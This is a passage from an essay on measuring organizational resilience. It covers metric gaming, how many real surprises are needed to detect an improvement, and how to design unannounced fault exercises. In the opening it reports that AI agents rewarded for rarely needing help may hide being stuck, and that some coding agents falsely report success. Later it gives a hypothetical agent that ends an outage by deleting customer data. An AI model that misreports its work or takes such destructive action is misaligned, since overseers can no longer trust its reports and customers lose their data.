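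AI agents can do the same. If a developer rewards an agent for rarely needing help, training may teach it to hide that it is stuck. Some coding agents already do this by reporting success.

Chuang and colleagues write that the grid was meant to show how one organization develops over time, not to rate or compare units. Keeping its results out of bonuses and rankings removes much of the reason to cheat. But managers tend to cut what nobody measures, and spare capacity is an obvious candidate. The company in Cook and Long's study rewarded engineers for joining the support group rather than for reaching a score, which is a reasonable compromise. Someone could still join and do little, but colleagues who shared the rotation would probably notice.

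### Judging readiness for what has not happened

Even an organization that measures its resilience honestly has to predict how its people will handle an event that nobody has described. Like a count of variety, the measurement can rule out readiness but not prove it.

Waiting for real surprises is too slow a way to measure resilience. Suppose a company contains half of its surprises before they do serious harm and hopes a new program will raise this to three quarters. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 58 surprises before the program and 58 after. At three surprises a year, that would take almost 40 years, by which time the staff, the software and the AI would all be different.

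Companies could pool their results or run exercises. Exercises provide more cases, but they only include faults that somebody has thought of. Outsiders should choose the fault, perhaps from a recent outage at another company, and the team should not know the date in advance. The people running the exercise should also record any damage the response causes. Strigini (2012), in *Fault tolerance and resilience*, points out that defenses flexible enough to deal with unknown threats can themselves behave in unforeseen and harmful ways. For example, an AI agent that ends an outage by deleting customer data should receive a lower score for that damage, even if it acted quickly.

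Teams that do well in exercises may not do well in real outages. A company with twenty on-call teams could test this by ranking them on their exercise performance, keeping the ranking secret from the teams and their managers, and comparing it with how well they handle real incidents over the next year.
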